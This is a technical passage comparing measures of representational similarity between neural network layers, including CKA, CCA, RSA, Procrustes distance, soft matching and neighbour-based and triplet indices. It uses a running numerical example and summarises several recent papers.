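Mean squared CCA and linear CKA both add up the squared overlaps between every principal component of one network's layer and every principal component of the other's. CCA weights all the overlaps equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two components' variances, so a shared pattern contributes much only if it is strong in both networks. If the layers have the same width, mean squared CCA equals the linear CKA of the whitened layers.

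In A, f has λ = 36 and g has λ = 4, and in B the values are swapped. Each feature has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, which gives 36 × 4 + 4 × 36 = 288 again. Both features match perfectly, but each is weak in one of the networks. Network C, with units f and 3h, shares only f with A, so its score with A is 36 × 4/1,312 ≈ 0.11.

The weighting can also hide a difference. A network with the units 3f and h shares A's strong feature but has a completely different weak one. Its CKA with A is 36²/1,312 ≈ 0.99, while its mean CCA with A is 0.5. The CKA formula squares the variances, which are 9 and 1 here, so a feature with 10 per cent of the variance contributes about 1 per cent of the score.

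Kornblith and colleagues looked for the components that make trained networks alike. They took two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and applied the Gram matrix of one to the components of the other. The two Gram matrices acted similarly on the largest components, but there were far fewer of these components than dimensions in the layer. The 64-unit layer before the output had about 10, the number of classes in the dataset. A high CKA score for that layer mostly reflects how the two networks separate the classes.

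Their experiments also include a case in which the weighting detects a real pattern. They trained ten transformers to translate English into German and compared the layers of the encoder, the part that reads the input sentence. These layers alternate between attention and feed-forward, and each begins by multiplying every unit by a separate factor. After this step, CKA showed that layers of the same type resembled each other more than layers of different types, and this pattern was consistent across networks. CCA could not show this because rescaling individual units never changes its score.

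### When RSA and CKA coincide

Researchers who use RSA and researchers who use CKA seldom cite each other. Williams (2025) proved in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that the two measures are the same apart from one step. He notes that mathematicians working on other problems had already published essentially the same result.

The squared Euclidean distance between the responses to inputs i and j follows from the Gram matrix:

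D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij

*Double centering* a table means subtracting the mean of each row and of each column and adding back the overall mean. In D, the term K_ii is the same all along row i, so subtracting row means removes it, and subtracting column means removes K_jj. This leaves −2 times the double-centered K. CKA is the *cosine similarity* of two double-centered Gram matrices, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of the square roots of their sums of squares. The factor of −2 cancels, so RSA gives exactly the linear CKA score if it uses squared Euclidean distances, double centering and cosine similarity.

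In the running example, every row and column of the distance tables has a mean of 20, so double centering subtracts 20 from every entry. The first row of A's table, (0, 4, 36, 40), becomes (−20, −16, 16, 20), and the first row of B's becomes (−20, 16, −16, 20). The products of matching entries add up to 400 − 256 − 256 + 400 = 288, and the squares in each row add up to 1,312. The other three rows give the same sums, so the score is 288/1,312 ≈ 0.22, the same as CKA's.

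These numbers also explain why the Pearson version of RSA is negative. The first product, 400, comes from comparing input 1 with itself, and the other three add up to −112. Ordinary RSA leaves out these self-comparisons, which form the diagonal of the table, and CKA includes them, so the positive CKA score here comes entirely from them. The diagonal is a quarter of the table with four inputs and a thousandth with a thousand inputs. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, name the diagonal as one source of the upward bias of such estimates in small samples.

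| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, squared distances, Pearson | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| RSA, squared distances, Spearman | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| RSA, squared distances, cosine, no centering | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| RSA, squared distances, cosine, double centering | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | 0.11 |

B is closer to A than C is under all five versions, but the scores differ so much in size, and even in sign, that one version's score is little help in predicting another's.

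Williams argues tentatively for centering. Distances are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two uncentered distance tables tends to be high regardless of how similar the networks are. Suppose one layer places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 along a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The two sets of activations are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9), and their cosine similarity is 18/(√18 × √162) = 1/3. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives an uncentered score below 1/3. He leaves open whether RSA should always include centering. His proof does not cover rank correlations, which Nili and colleagues recommend, so a published RSA score based on Spearman correlation is not equivalent to a CKA score.

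CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices. The *centered kernel distance* that Xiong and colleagues study is the straight-line distance between the same matrices, after dividing each by the number of units and averaging over pairs of inputs. For A and B, the squared distance is 20.5 + 20.5 − 2 × 4.5 = 32. Unlike CKA, the distance changes when the activations grow. Its square has an unbiased estimator, which Xiong and colleagues prove CKA lacks. They also cite an earlier result that the distance is the average difference, over random tasks, between the signals that linear decoders would read out of the two layers.

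### The Gaussian kernel

Linear CKA detects only linear relations between layers. To capture others, Kornblith and colleagues also use a Gaussian kernel, which they call the RBF (radial basis function) kernel:

k(x_i, x_j) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/(2σ²))

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical responses and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly it falls, and so how much small distances count relative to large ones. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between responses in each layer, which keeps the score unchanged under isotropic scaling. They found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most experiments, and used the linear one by default.

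The bandwidth can nevertheless determine the score. In the running example, the median distance is 6 in both A and B. When σ equals the median, RBF CKA is 0.22, the same as linear CKA to two decimals. It rises to 0.38 at 0.4 times the median and to 0.91 at 0.2 times the median. With such a narrow kernel, each input is similar to almost nothing but itself in both A and B. The score for A and C at this bandwidth is also 0.91. In general, if all the inputs have different activations, RBF CKA approaches 1 for any two layers as the bandwidth shrinks.

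RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, as Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*. When σ is large, the kernel's exponent is close to 0, and exp(−u) ≈ 1 − u for small u. Centering removes the constant 1 and leaves the squared distances, which give the same score as dot products once centered. The difference between RBF and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The result fails without centering.

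Alvarez also found that the bandwidth needed for this to happen depends on the layer's *eccentricity*, the largest distance between two inputs divided by the median distance. To detect nonlinear relations, he recommends keeping σ, measured in units of the median distance, below the eccentricity. His experiments compared hidden layers of small networks trained on twelve datasets, with bandwidths from 1/16 to 256 times the median. On several classification datasets, the two kernels' scores differed by more than 20 per cent when the bandwidth was a quarter of the median or less, and on one of them by more than 70 per cent in the wider networks. On most of the regression datasets, the difference stayed small at every bandwidth.

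The equivalence with RSA also holds for this kernel. Williams shows that the matching dissimilarity is 2 − 2k, which grows with distance but levels off at 2. RSA researchers had separately developed a similar idea, *topological RSA*, which flattens out large distances so that the comparison depends more on which inputs are neighbours.

A score of 0 also implies more with a Gaussian kernel than with a linear one. If linear CKA is 0, no unit in one layer covaries with any unit in the other, but the layers may still be related. If HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is 0 over the whole distribution of inputs, not just a sample, the two layers are statistically independent. For example, the pattern h from network C is the product of f and g, so A's two units determine it completely. A layer whose only unit is h still has a linear CKA of 0 with A, but its RBF CKA with A is 0.17 when the bandwidth is 0.4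 times the median distance.

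## Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Procrustes distance aligns the units of two layers before comparing them, which CKA and RSA do not do. It treats each layer's responses as a cloud of points, one per input, and rotates or reflects one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other. This leaves the distances within the cloud unchanged. The distance is the gap that remains between the two clouds.

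### The orthogonal Procrustes problem

Let X and Y be centered representation matrices of the same width. The problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖X − YQ‖, where multiplying by Q rotates or reflects Y, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give the standard solution, due to Schönemann:

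1. Expand the square: ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ). Rotating Y does not change its norm, so the best Q is the one that makes the trace largest.
2. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ. Up to a constant, XᵀY is the cross-covariance of the two layers' units. Call its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on.
3. Move U to the end of the trace, which becomes tr(SZ) = Σ_i σ_i z_ii, with Z = VᵀQU.
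4. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives Q = VUᵀ and a trace of Σ_i σ_i.

The Procrustes distance is therefore

d(X, Y) = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σ_i σ_i)

This distance grows with the activations, so researchers often divide each matrix by its norm first. Two versions then depend only on the cosine c:

c = Σ_i σ_i/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖), normalised distance = √(2 − 2c), angular distance = arccos c

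In the running example, XᵀY for networks A and B is 12 times the identity matrix. Its singular values are both 12, and the squared norms of X and Y are both 40. The cosine is 24/40 = 0.6, the normalised distance is √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and the angle is about 0.93 radians. The best Q is the identity, so no rotation brings B closer to A.

Linear CKA between A and B is only 0.22 because CKA squares the same singular values, which gives strong shared features more weight. The network with units 3f and h, which shares only A's strong feature, scores 0.99 with A on CKA but 0.9 on c.

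*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) derives a limit on how far the two scores can diverge. c² is at most r times CKA, where r is the number of dimensions occupied by whichever layer occupies fewer. For A and B this limit is 0.44, and c² is 0.36. In layers with hundreds of dimensions the limit rules out very little, and the scores can differ two- to threefold.

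They also proved that one can compute Procrustes distance from the Gram matrices alone, without finding a rotation. Computed this way, it is the Bures distance from quantum information theory. So although Procrustes distance aligns units, it uses only the relations between inputs that CKA uses. It is 0 exactly when the distance between every pair of inputs is the same in both layers.

### What makes a distance a metric

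A distance is a *metric* if it is 0 only between items that count as equivalent, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the *triangle inequality*, which means that the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Linear regression fails the second condition because predicting X from Y gives a different score from predicting Y from X.

CKA as usually reported fails the third condition, the triangle inequality, when 1 − CKA is taken as the distance. Suppose network D has the units f and g at equal strength. D is then 0.22 from A and 0.22 from B, but A is 0.78 from B, more than the sum of the other two distances, 0.44. A clustering algorithm might group A and B together because both are close to D, even though they are far from each other.

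CKA is the cosine of an angle, and reporting the angle itself, arccos(CKA), fixes the problem because Williams and colleagues show that it is a metric. D is then 0.67 from both A and B, and A is 1.35 from B. The Procrustes angle also satisfies the triangle inequality, with distances of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.93 for the same pairs, but 1 − c does not.

Williams and colleagues found violations of the triangle inequality in real data. When they compared responses from 48 regions of the mouse brain using 1 − c, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions violated it. RSA with Spearman correlation produced 14 violations. In the first layer of networks from NAS-Bench-101, a large collection of trained image classifiers, about 10 per cent of 100,000 sampled pairs violated it under 1 − c. Using the angle instead of 1 − c changed how the brain regions clustered, although the two cluster trees were about 85 per cent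 similar.

A metric also lets us define the average of several networks as the representation with the smallest total squared distance to them. For two networks, this is the midpoint of the shortest path between them. With the Procrustes angle, scaling both matrices to norm 1, aligning them and adding them gives this midpoint. A and B are already aligned and have the same norm, and their sum is (4f, 4g), so their average is network D, which weights both features equally.

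He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, used these paths to study data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to make a network more robust. They trained image classifiers from the same random initialization, varying only how much noise they added to the images. The distances between the networks' second-layer representations followed the noise level in an orderly way only after rotation, so even a shared initialization did not keep the units lined up.

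He and colleagues also measured the angles between paths. They compared eight kinds of augmentation, each of which moved the representation away from that of a network trained without any. The paths met at angles of roughly 60 to 81 degrees. Two random directions in a space of about a million dimensions almost always meet at close to 90 degrees, so the augmentations had partly similar effects. Averaging the predictions of two networks tended to improve accuracy more when the angle between their paths was wider.

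Procrustes alignment matches the points themselves, so it can also identify which inputs moved most, which a CKA-based distance does not do directly. When He and colleagues converted 3 per cent of training images to grayscale, the most displaced images in an early layer shared features such as bright backgrounds and diagonal edges. They found no obvious pattern in the layer before the output.

Many standard statistical tools need points in Euclidean space, which these metrics do not provide. Williams and colleagues therefore assigned each network a point in such a space so that straight-line distances approximated the angles. With about 20 dimensions, 95 per cent of the distances were off by at most about 5 per cent for the brain regions and 10 per cent for 2,000 classifiers. Two dimensions, the usual choice for a plot, distorted the distances badly.

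### Choosing the allowed alignments

Procrustes distance belongs to a family that Williams and colleagues call *generalized shape metrics*. To build one, a researcher chooses a way to preprocess each layer and a set of allowed alignments. The metric is the smallest distance between the two preprocessed layers across all allowed alignments.

Williams et al. (2021) proved that the distance remaining after the best alignment is a metric if the allowed alignments form a *group* of *isometries*. An isometry preserves distances. A group includes the option of changing nothing, the reverse of every alignment, and the combination of any two. These conditions guarantee the triangle inequality. Suppose we align Y with Z, then apply to both the alignment that best matches Z to X. The second step doesn't change the distance between Y and Z, and the combined alignment of Y is itself allowed, so the distance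 between X and Y after the best direct alignment is at most the sum of the other two distances.

Every linear isometry here is an orthogonal transformation, so the group can be at most the set of all rotations and reflections. To ignore stretching as well, one has to remove it beforehand by whitening. Williams and colleagues whiten partially, with a setting α between 0 and 1:

X^φ = X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

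With α = 1, the layer is not whitened and the metric is the Procrustes angle. With α = 0, the layer is fully whitened and c is the mean canonical correlation, so arccos(c) is a metric based on CCA. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) treats a network's successive layers as points along a path. It uses α = 0 because the extra invariance makes layers of different shapes easier to compare.

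Between these extremes, the score depends on the formula and the scale of the activations as well as α, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both. For A and B, c is 0.6 at α = 1 and 1 at α = 0. At α = 0.5 the formula gives 0.72, but multiplying the activations in both networks by ten lowers this to 0.62, because the whitened part stays the same size while the other part grows. The paper's supplement uses another formula, X((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2), which gives the same scores at both extremes but 0.995 at α = 0.5.

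No rotation turns 512 units into 768, so for two layers of different widths, Williams and colleagues suggest reducing both to the same number of principal components or adding columns of zeros to the narrower one. Harvey and colleagues showed that Procrustes distance needs neither step, because the formula with singular values works for any two widths and remains a metric. It gives the same result as adding zeros. For instance, a layer whose only unit is f has a cosine of 0.95 with A and 0.32 with B.

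Reducing the number of dimensions can still save computation, since the running time of the decomposition grows with the cube of the width. He and colleagues kept only the top 1,000 components of wider layers. These preserved at least 75 per cent of the variance, so the distances may have left out up to a quarter of it.

In convolutional layers, treating each position-channel pair as a unit lets the rotation mix positions. Williams and colleagues used images of digits to show that images with scrambled pixels are then equivalent to intact ones. They propose a metric that rotates only the channels and allows the image to shift as a whole. The best shifts were usually close to zero, so they left them out to save computation.

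### Matching single units

The strictest group in common use contains only permutations, which reorder the units without mixing them. The resulting one-to-one matching distance detects differences in what individual units respond to, which rotation-invariant distances can miss, but it requires layers of equal width.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction by letting a unit divide its match among several partners. If x_i and y_j are the activation patterns of single units, the distance is

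d_T(X, Y) = √(min_P Σ_ij P_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²)

where P_ij ≥ 0 is the weight of the match between units i and j. Each unit of X has a total weight of 1/p_X and each unit of Y has 1/p_Y, where p_X and p_Y are the two widths. This is a transport problem: the units of X send out equal shares of material, the units of Y receive equal shares, and P is the cheapest way to ship it. If the widths are equal, the best plan is a one-to-one matching, and the distance is the one-to-one distance divided by the square root of the width. The soft matching distance is also a metric.

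A related score centers each unit, scales it to length 1, and maximises a weighted sum of correlations instead of using distances. This score is the same in both directions, unlike one that pairs each unit with its best partner, as Li and colleagues did in one of their analyses. Khosla and Williams illustrate the problem with best-partner matching using two three-unit networks that have nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains a match for every unit in both. Best-partner matching gives each small network a perfect score with the large one, while soft matching gives 0.5.

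The last column of the table compares A with a copy rotated by 45 degrees, whose units are (3f + g)/√2 and (3f − g)/√2.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and rotated A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes cosine c | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Normalised Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Procrustes angle, in radians | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Soft matching correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

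Only soft matching detects the rotation. Its correlation version does not detect the difference in emphasis between A and B, because it rescales each unit separately. Its distance version keeps the units' sizes and gives a distance of 4 between A and B.

Khosla and Williams used the correlation score to test whether trained networks share individual units or only the space that the units span. They took two image classifiers trained from different random starts and gradually rotated the activations of one. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, whereas rotation would have made no difference on average if the units had no special relation. The score also fell for networks with different designs or training datasets. The match between units was better than chance but far from exact. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities such as rectified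 linear units favour particular axes because they act on each unit separately.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) supports the same conclusion in a special case. If two networks solve a task so hard that it requires every unit's nonlinearity, and a linear map relates their activations exactly at two adjacent layers, then the units of the earlier layer match one to one, up to rescaling. Strict and loose measures would then largely agree, but most trained networks probably don't meet this condition because they have more units than their task requires.

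*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching to layers as well as units, so it can compare networks of different depths. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) rank soft matching, Procrustes alignment and linear regression from strictest to loosest, and find that the stricter measures better distinguish families of vision models.

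### Distances along the data

All these measures depend on where the inputs lie in activation space. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, argue that distances along the surface formed by the data are more informative about a network's computation. A flat sheet and the same sheet rolled into a Swiss roll have identical distances along the surface, but Procrustes and CKA rate them as very different.

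Metric similarity analysis compares how two networks stretch the data around each input. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to position on the input surface. Then G = JᵀJ determines how long any small step on that surface becomes in the layer. For two networks with matrices G and G′, solving Gv = λG′v gives the factors λ by which the first stretches squared lengths relative to the second. The local distance is 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), and the method averages this distance over the inputs.

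Suppose f and g were continuous coordinates of the input instead of patterns over four inputs. A would stretch f three times as much as g, and B would do the reverse, so λ would be 9 in one direction and 1/9 in the other. The distance would be 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89, out of a maximum of 1.

Rolling up the sheet no longer affects the distance, but neither does magnifying a region equally in all directions, even if the amount varies from region to region. If the inputs vary along only one dimension, λ_min and λ_max are equal, so the distance is always 0. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that other matrix distances could replace theirs, including some that respond to scale. The method also needs derivatives, so computing it from a table of activations requires a way to estimate how they change between nearby inputs.

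## Nearest-neighbour and rank-based measures

CKA and Procrustes distance depend on how far apart a network places its inputs. Nearest-neighbour measures use only the identity of each input's nearest neighbours, and rank-based measures use only the order of the distances. In the running example, input 1 is closest to input 2 in network A and to input 3 in network B, and it is farthest from input 4 in both.

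### Counting shared neighbours

The simplest measure counts the neighbours that two layers have in common:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of inputs in each layer.
2. For each input i, list the k other inputs closest to it. Call the lists N_X(i) and N_Y(i).
3. Divide the number of inputs on both lists by k.
4. Average the result over all n inputs.

This is *mutual nearest-neighbour alignment*, or neighbour overlap. "Mutual" refers to neighbours that the two networks share, not to inputs that are each other's neighbours. The measure became popular through the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable models converge on one representation. The older *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs on the two lists combined. If the two networks share half of an input's neighbours, its overlap is 0.5 and its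 Jaccard similarity is 1/3.

At k = 1, A and B share no neighbours, so the overlap is 0. At k = 2, input 1 has the neighbours 2 and 3 in both networks, and each of the other inputs also has the same two neighbours in both, so the overlap is 1. At k = 3, every input is a neighbour of every other, so any two networks would score 1.

Two unrelated networks also share some neighbours by chance. Each neighbour of input i in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other network's list, which Gröger and colleagues derive as the expected overlap. With k = 10, that is about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and 0.10 for 100 inputs. An overlap of 0.1 is about ten times chance for the larger set but no better than chance for the smaller. In the running example, chance is 0.33 at k = 1 and 0.67 at k = 2, so the perfect score at k = 2 is less impressive than it looks.

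This formula does not depend on layer width, whereas the chance level of CKA rises with width. The correction that Gröger and colleagues applied to SVCCA works for any measure. They shuffle the pairing of inputs a few hundred times, recompute the score each time, and take the 95th percentile τ of the shuffled scores. They then report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score, or 0 if s is below τ. Researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, which tends to be higher for deeper networks by chance alone. In that case, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search.

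The scale of structure that the score measures depends as much on the number of inputs as on k. The ten nearest of 10,000 images are usually much closer than the ten nearest of 1,000. This probably explains a result from Soares and colleagues, who estimated neighbour overlap on 10,000 images by averaging over batches of 1,000. Beyond some point, adding more batches no longer reduced the error.

The distance function can matter even more. Standard software often ranks neighbours by dot product instead of Euclidean distance. An input with very large activations then has a large dot product with many others and replaces their real neighbours in the ranking. Soares and colleagues moved 2 per cent of the inputs, some of them very far, and compared the altered layer with the original. Neighbour overlap fell almost to 0 with dot products but stayed near 1 with Euclidean distance.

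*Cycle-kNN* is the fraction of inputs i for which at least one of i's neighbours in Y has i among its own neighbours in X. Gröger and colleagues describe it as stricter than neighbour overlap, but its score can be higher because one such neighbour is enough. For example, networks A and C have an overlap of 0.5 at k = 2 and a cycle-kNN score of 1.

### Order and closeness among the neighbours

Neighbour overlap ignores the order within a list. *Rank similarity* gives more credit to neighbours that are close in both networks. If a shared neighbour has rank r in one list and r′ in the other, it contributes

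2/((1 + |r − r′|)(r + r′))

In rank similarity, a neighbour ranked first in both lists contributes 1, and one ranked second in both contributes 1/2. For each input, the sum over its m shared neighbours is divided by its maximum, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. At k = 2, A and B share both neighbours but rank them in opposite order, so each neighbour contributes 2/(2 × 3) = 1/3 and the score is (2/3)/1.5 ≈ 0.44. Because the divisor depends only on the number of shared neighbours, an input with a single shared neighbour gets a perfect score if that neighbour ranks first in both lists. A joint version corrects this by multiplying rank similarity by Jaccard similarity.

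*Second-order cosine similarity* also uses how similar each neighbour is to the input. For each input, it takes all the inputs on either network's neighbour list and computes their cosine similarity to that input in each network. This gives one vector of similarities per network, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, averaged over inputs. For input 1, the cosines with inputs 2 and 3 are 0.8 and −0.8 in A and −0.8 and 0.8 in B, so the score for that input is −1.

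Klabunde and colleagues list all of these measures as invariant to rotations and isotropic scaling. Adding a constant to every input's activations changes the second-order score, because it changes the angles. Whether it changes Jaccard and rank similarity depends on the distance function.

*CKNNA* (centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment) applies the CKA formula after setting most entries of the Gram matrices to zero. The numerator keeps only the entries for pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both networks. Published definitions of the denominator differ. Gröger and colleagues normalise each network by the entries for its own neighbours, so the score falls when the networks have different neighbours. Soares and colleagues use only the shared neighbours in the denominator too, so the score reflects how well the values for those pairs agree.

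| Measure | A and B, k = 1 | A and B, k = 2 | A and C, k = 1 | A and C, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Rank similarity | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second-order cosine similarity | −1 | −1 | −0.99 | −0.28 |
| CKNNA, each network's own neighbours | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.38 |
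| CKNNA, shared neighbours only | undefined | −1 | undefined | −1 |

Unlike linear CKA, CKNNA can be negative. A and B have the same neighbours at k = 2, but the dot products with those neighbours have opposite signs, and the score leaves out the entries on which the networks agree, such as each input with itself. A score of −1 is unlikely with thousands of inputs, because close neighbours then usually have positive dot products. The difference between −0.38 and −1 for A and C matters more in practice, since both scores would be called CKNNA.

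### Kernel alignment on a manifold

CKNNA removes distant pairs but still uses the raw dot products of the rest, so inputs with large activations can dominate it. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, rescale each neighbourhood instead. Their kernel comes from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, which assumes that the data lie on a curved surface, or manifold. Each input's nearest neighbour gets the highest weight, and the weights of its other k − 1 neighbours fall with their distance beyond the nearest one. Each input has its own bandwidth, set so that its weights add up to the same total as every other input's. The score, MKA, is the normalised overlap of the two representations' tables of weights after their rows are centred.

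Islam and colleagues compared MKA with CKA on shapes with known relationships. In one test, 500 points formed five concentric rings that merged one by one into a single ring, so the similarity score should fall with each merge. CKA with a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth did not track the merging, while MKA ordered the steps correctly at every k they tried. Gaussian CKA restricted to nearest neighbours did so only at small k. They also compared a flat strip rolled into a spiral with one bent into an S. CKA at the median bandwidth gave this pair a low score, while MKA gave it a high one.

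These tests are built on the assumption that position along the surface is what matters, so they favour a measure built on the same assumption. The advantage was smaller on the trained networks in the *ReSi* benchmark. MKA ranked best for vision models, only slightly ahead of neighbour-restricted CKA, but ordinary CKA was clearly better for language models.

### Comparing the order of distances

The *triplet similarity index* (TSI) of Soares and colleagues does not require choosing a neighbourhood size k. Each triplet consists of an anchor input and two others, and TSI is the share of all triplets in which the same one of those two is closer to the anchor in both networks. The *quadruplet similarity index* (QSI) uses four different inputs and compares whether the first two are closer together than the last two in each network.

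With input 1 as the anchor, A and B order inputs 2 and 3 differently, but both place them closer than input 4. The other anchors follow the same pattern, so TSI is 2/3 for A and B. It is 1/3 for A and C. QSI is 1 for both pairs of networks, because four inputs allow only three comparisons between pairs that share no input, and all three are ties in every network.

Soares and colleagues proved that, without ties, TSI is 1 exactly when neighbour overlap is 1 at every k from 1 to n − 2. Otherwise, TSI is at most an average of the overlaps weighted in proportion to k, so larger neighbourhoods count more. For A and B, this limit is (1 × 0 + 2 × 1)/3 = 2/3, which equals their score.

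TSI and QSI are also related to RSA with Kendall's τ. Weighting TSI by 4/(n + 1) and QSI by (n − 3)/(n + 1) and adding them gives the share of all comparisons between two distances that have the same result in both networks. For A and B, this is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.73, or 11 of the 15 comparisons. Without ties, Kendall's τ is this share rescaled to run from −1 to 1. With 1,000 inputs, triplets make up only 0.4 per cent of the comparisons, so RSA with Kendall's τ is nearly the same measure as QSI, apart from this rescaling.

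TSI and QSI are easy to interpret because unrelated networks score about 0.5 regardless of the number of inputs or units, as long as ties are rare. When Soares and colleagues varied both numbers for random, unrelated representations, TSI and QSI stayed near 0.5, while CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA scores ranged over almost the whole scale. The similarity between a vision transformer and its fully trained version rose from near 0.5 to 1 over training.

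Sampling makes the indices quick to compute. There are about a trillion ordered triplets among 10,000 inputs, but 18,445 random ones are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. This number does not depend on the size of the dataset.

### What the measures gain and lose

Neighbour and triplet scores depend only on the order of distances, so no single input can affect them just by being very far from the others. If 20 of 1,000 inputs move arbitrarily far, the 94 per cent of triplets that contain none of them are unaffected. Stretching a layer also has no effect if it preserves the order of distances. For example, a network with units 1.1f and g has the same neighbours as A, which has units 3f and g, so the two score 1 on every triplet and neighbour-overlap measure, but their linear CKA is 0.84.

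However, small changes in a representation can greatly change the score. Reducing the first unit from 1.1f to 0.9f makes input 3 closer to input 1 than input 2 is. The overlap between these two networks is 0 at k = 1, although their linear CKA is 0.98. If many distances are nearly equal, a low overlap may mean only that their order differs between the networks.

Neighbour overlap also ignores the global arrangement. Soares and colleagues describe three tight, widely separated groups of inputs, with the third much closer to the first than to the second. Moving the third group next to the second changes the global layout, but neighbour overlap and CKNNA stay at 1 if k is smaller than the group size, while TSI and QSI fall. Shuffling the inputs inside one of two distant groups changes only the local arrangement. Neighbour overlap then stays at 1 when k covers the rest of the group, and CKA stays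 close to 1, but TSI and QSI fall.

TSI can miss changes of scale between groups. If four inputs lie on a line at 0, 1, 100 and 102, and the last one moves to 101, the order of distances from each input to the others stays the same, so TSI is 1. QSI drops to 1/3, partly because the two inputs on the right are no longer farther apart than the two on the left.

### Relational structure and numerical geometry

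Two networks that agree on which inputs are neighbours may still disagree on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Neighbour overlap at k = 10 correlated with the language model's capability at 0.85 before correction for chance and 0.84 after. For linear CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global geometry.

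Gröger and colleagues then used CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel to test whether the models agree on local distances. The raw scores were near 1, but for most pairs of models they were no higher than the scores after shuffling. They infer that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. The test is weak, though, because a kernel this narrow gives any two layers a score near 1 and leaves little information about distances. Some agreement appeared at a wider bandwidth.

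*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap also differs from CKA in two ways at once: overlap is local and uses only the identity of neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical values. The paper separates these two differences by using four measures on the same kind of data: 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 image–text pairs.

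For local structure, You and colleagues used neighbour overlap at k = 10. For global structure, they connected all the inputs into a *minimum spanning tree* for each network. This tree can be built by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and linking each pair that is not already connected through other links. Each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. For A and B it is 2/3.

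To add geometry, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y|/τ)

D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two networks, each divided by the 90th percentile of distances in its layer. The setting τ controls how closely the distances must agree and is unrelated to the τ in the correction for chance. The table lists the share of the original score that remained, averaged over the 204 pairs after correction for chance.

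| τ | Weight if two distances differ by 10 per cent | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Without the weights, all 204 pairs scored above chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that the models converge on relational structure at both scales, but that agreement on distances is much weaker.

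The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the input's shortest link. More than half of the tree's links are therefore nearest-neighbour links. This may explain much of the 0.968 rank correlation between the two scores across the model pairs.

Some of the drop in the table also occurs because weights below 1 can only lower a score. You and colleagues therefore emphasise the trend with model size more, which became significantly flatter as τ shrank. The strictness of the settings also matters. The scores at τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are roughly what would result if the distances to shared neighbours typically differed by 10 to 20 per cent. Whether that counts as agreement depends on how much distances vary within a layer. If most of them are nearly equal, unrelated networks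 could match as closely.

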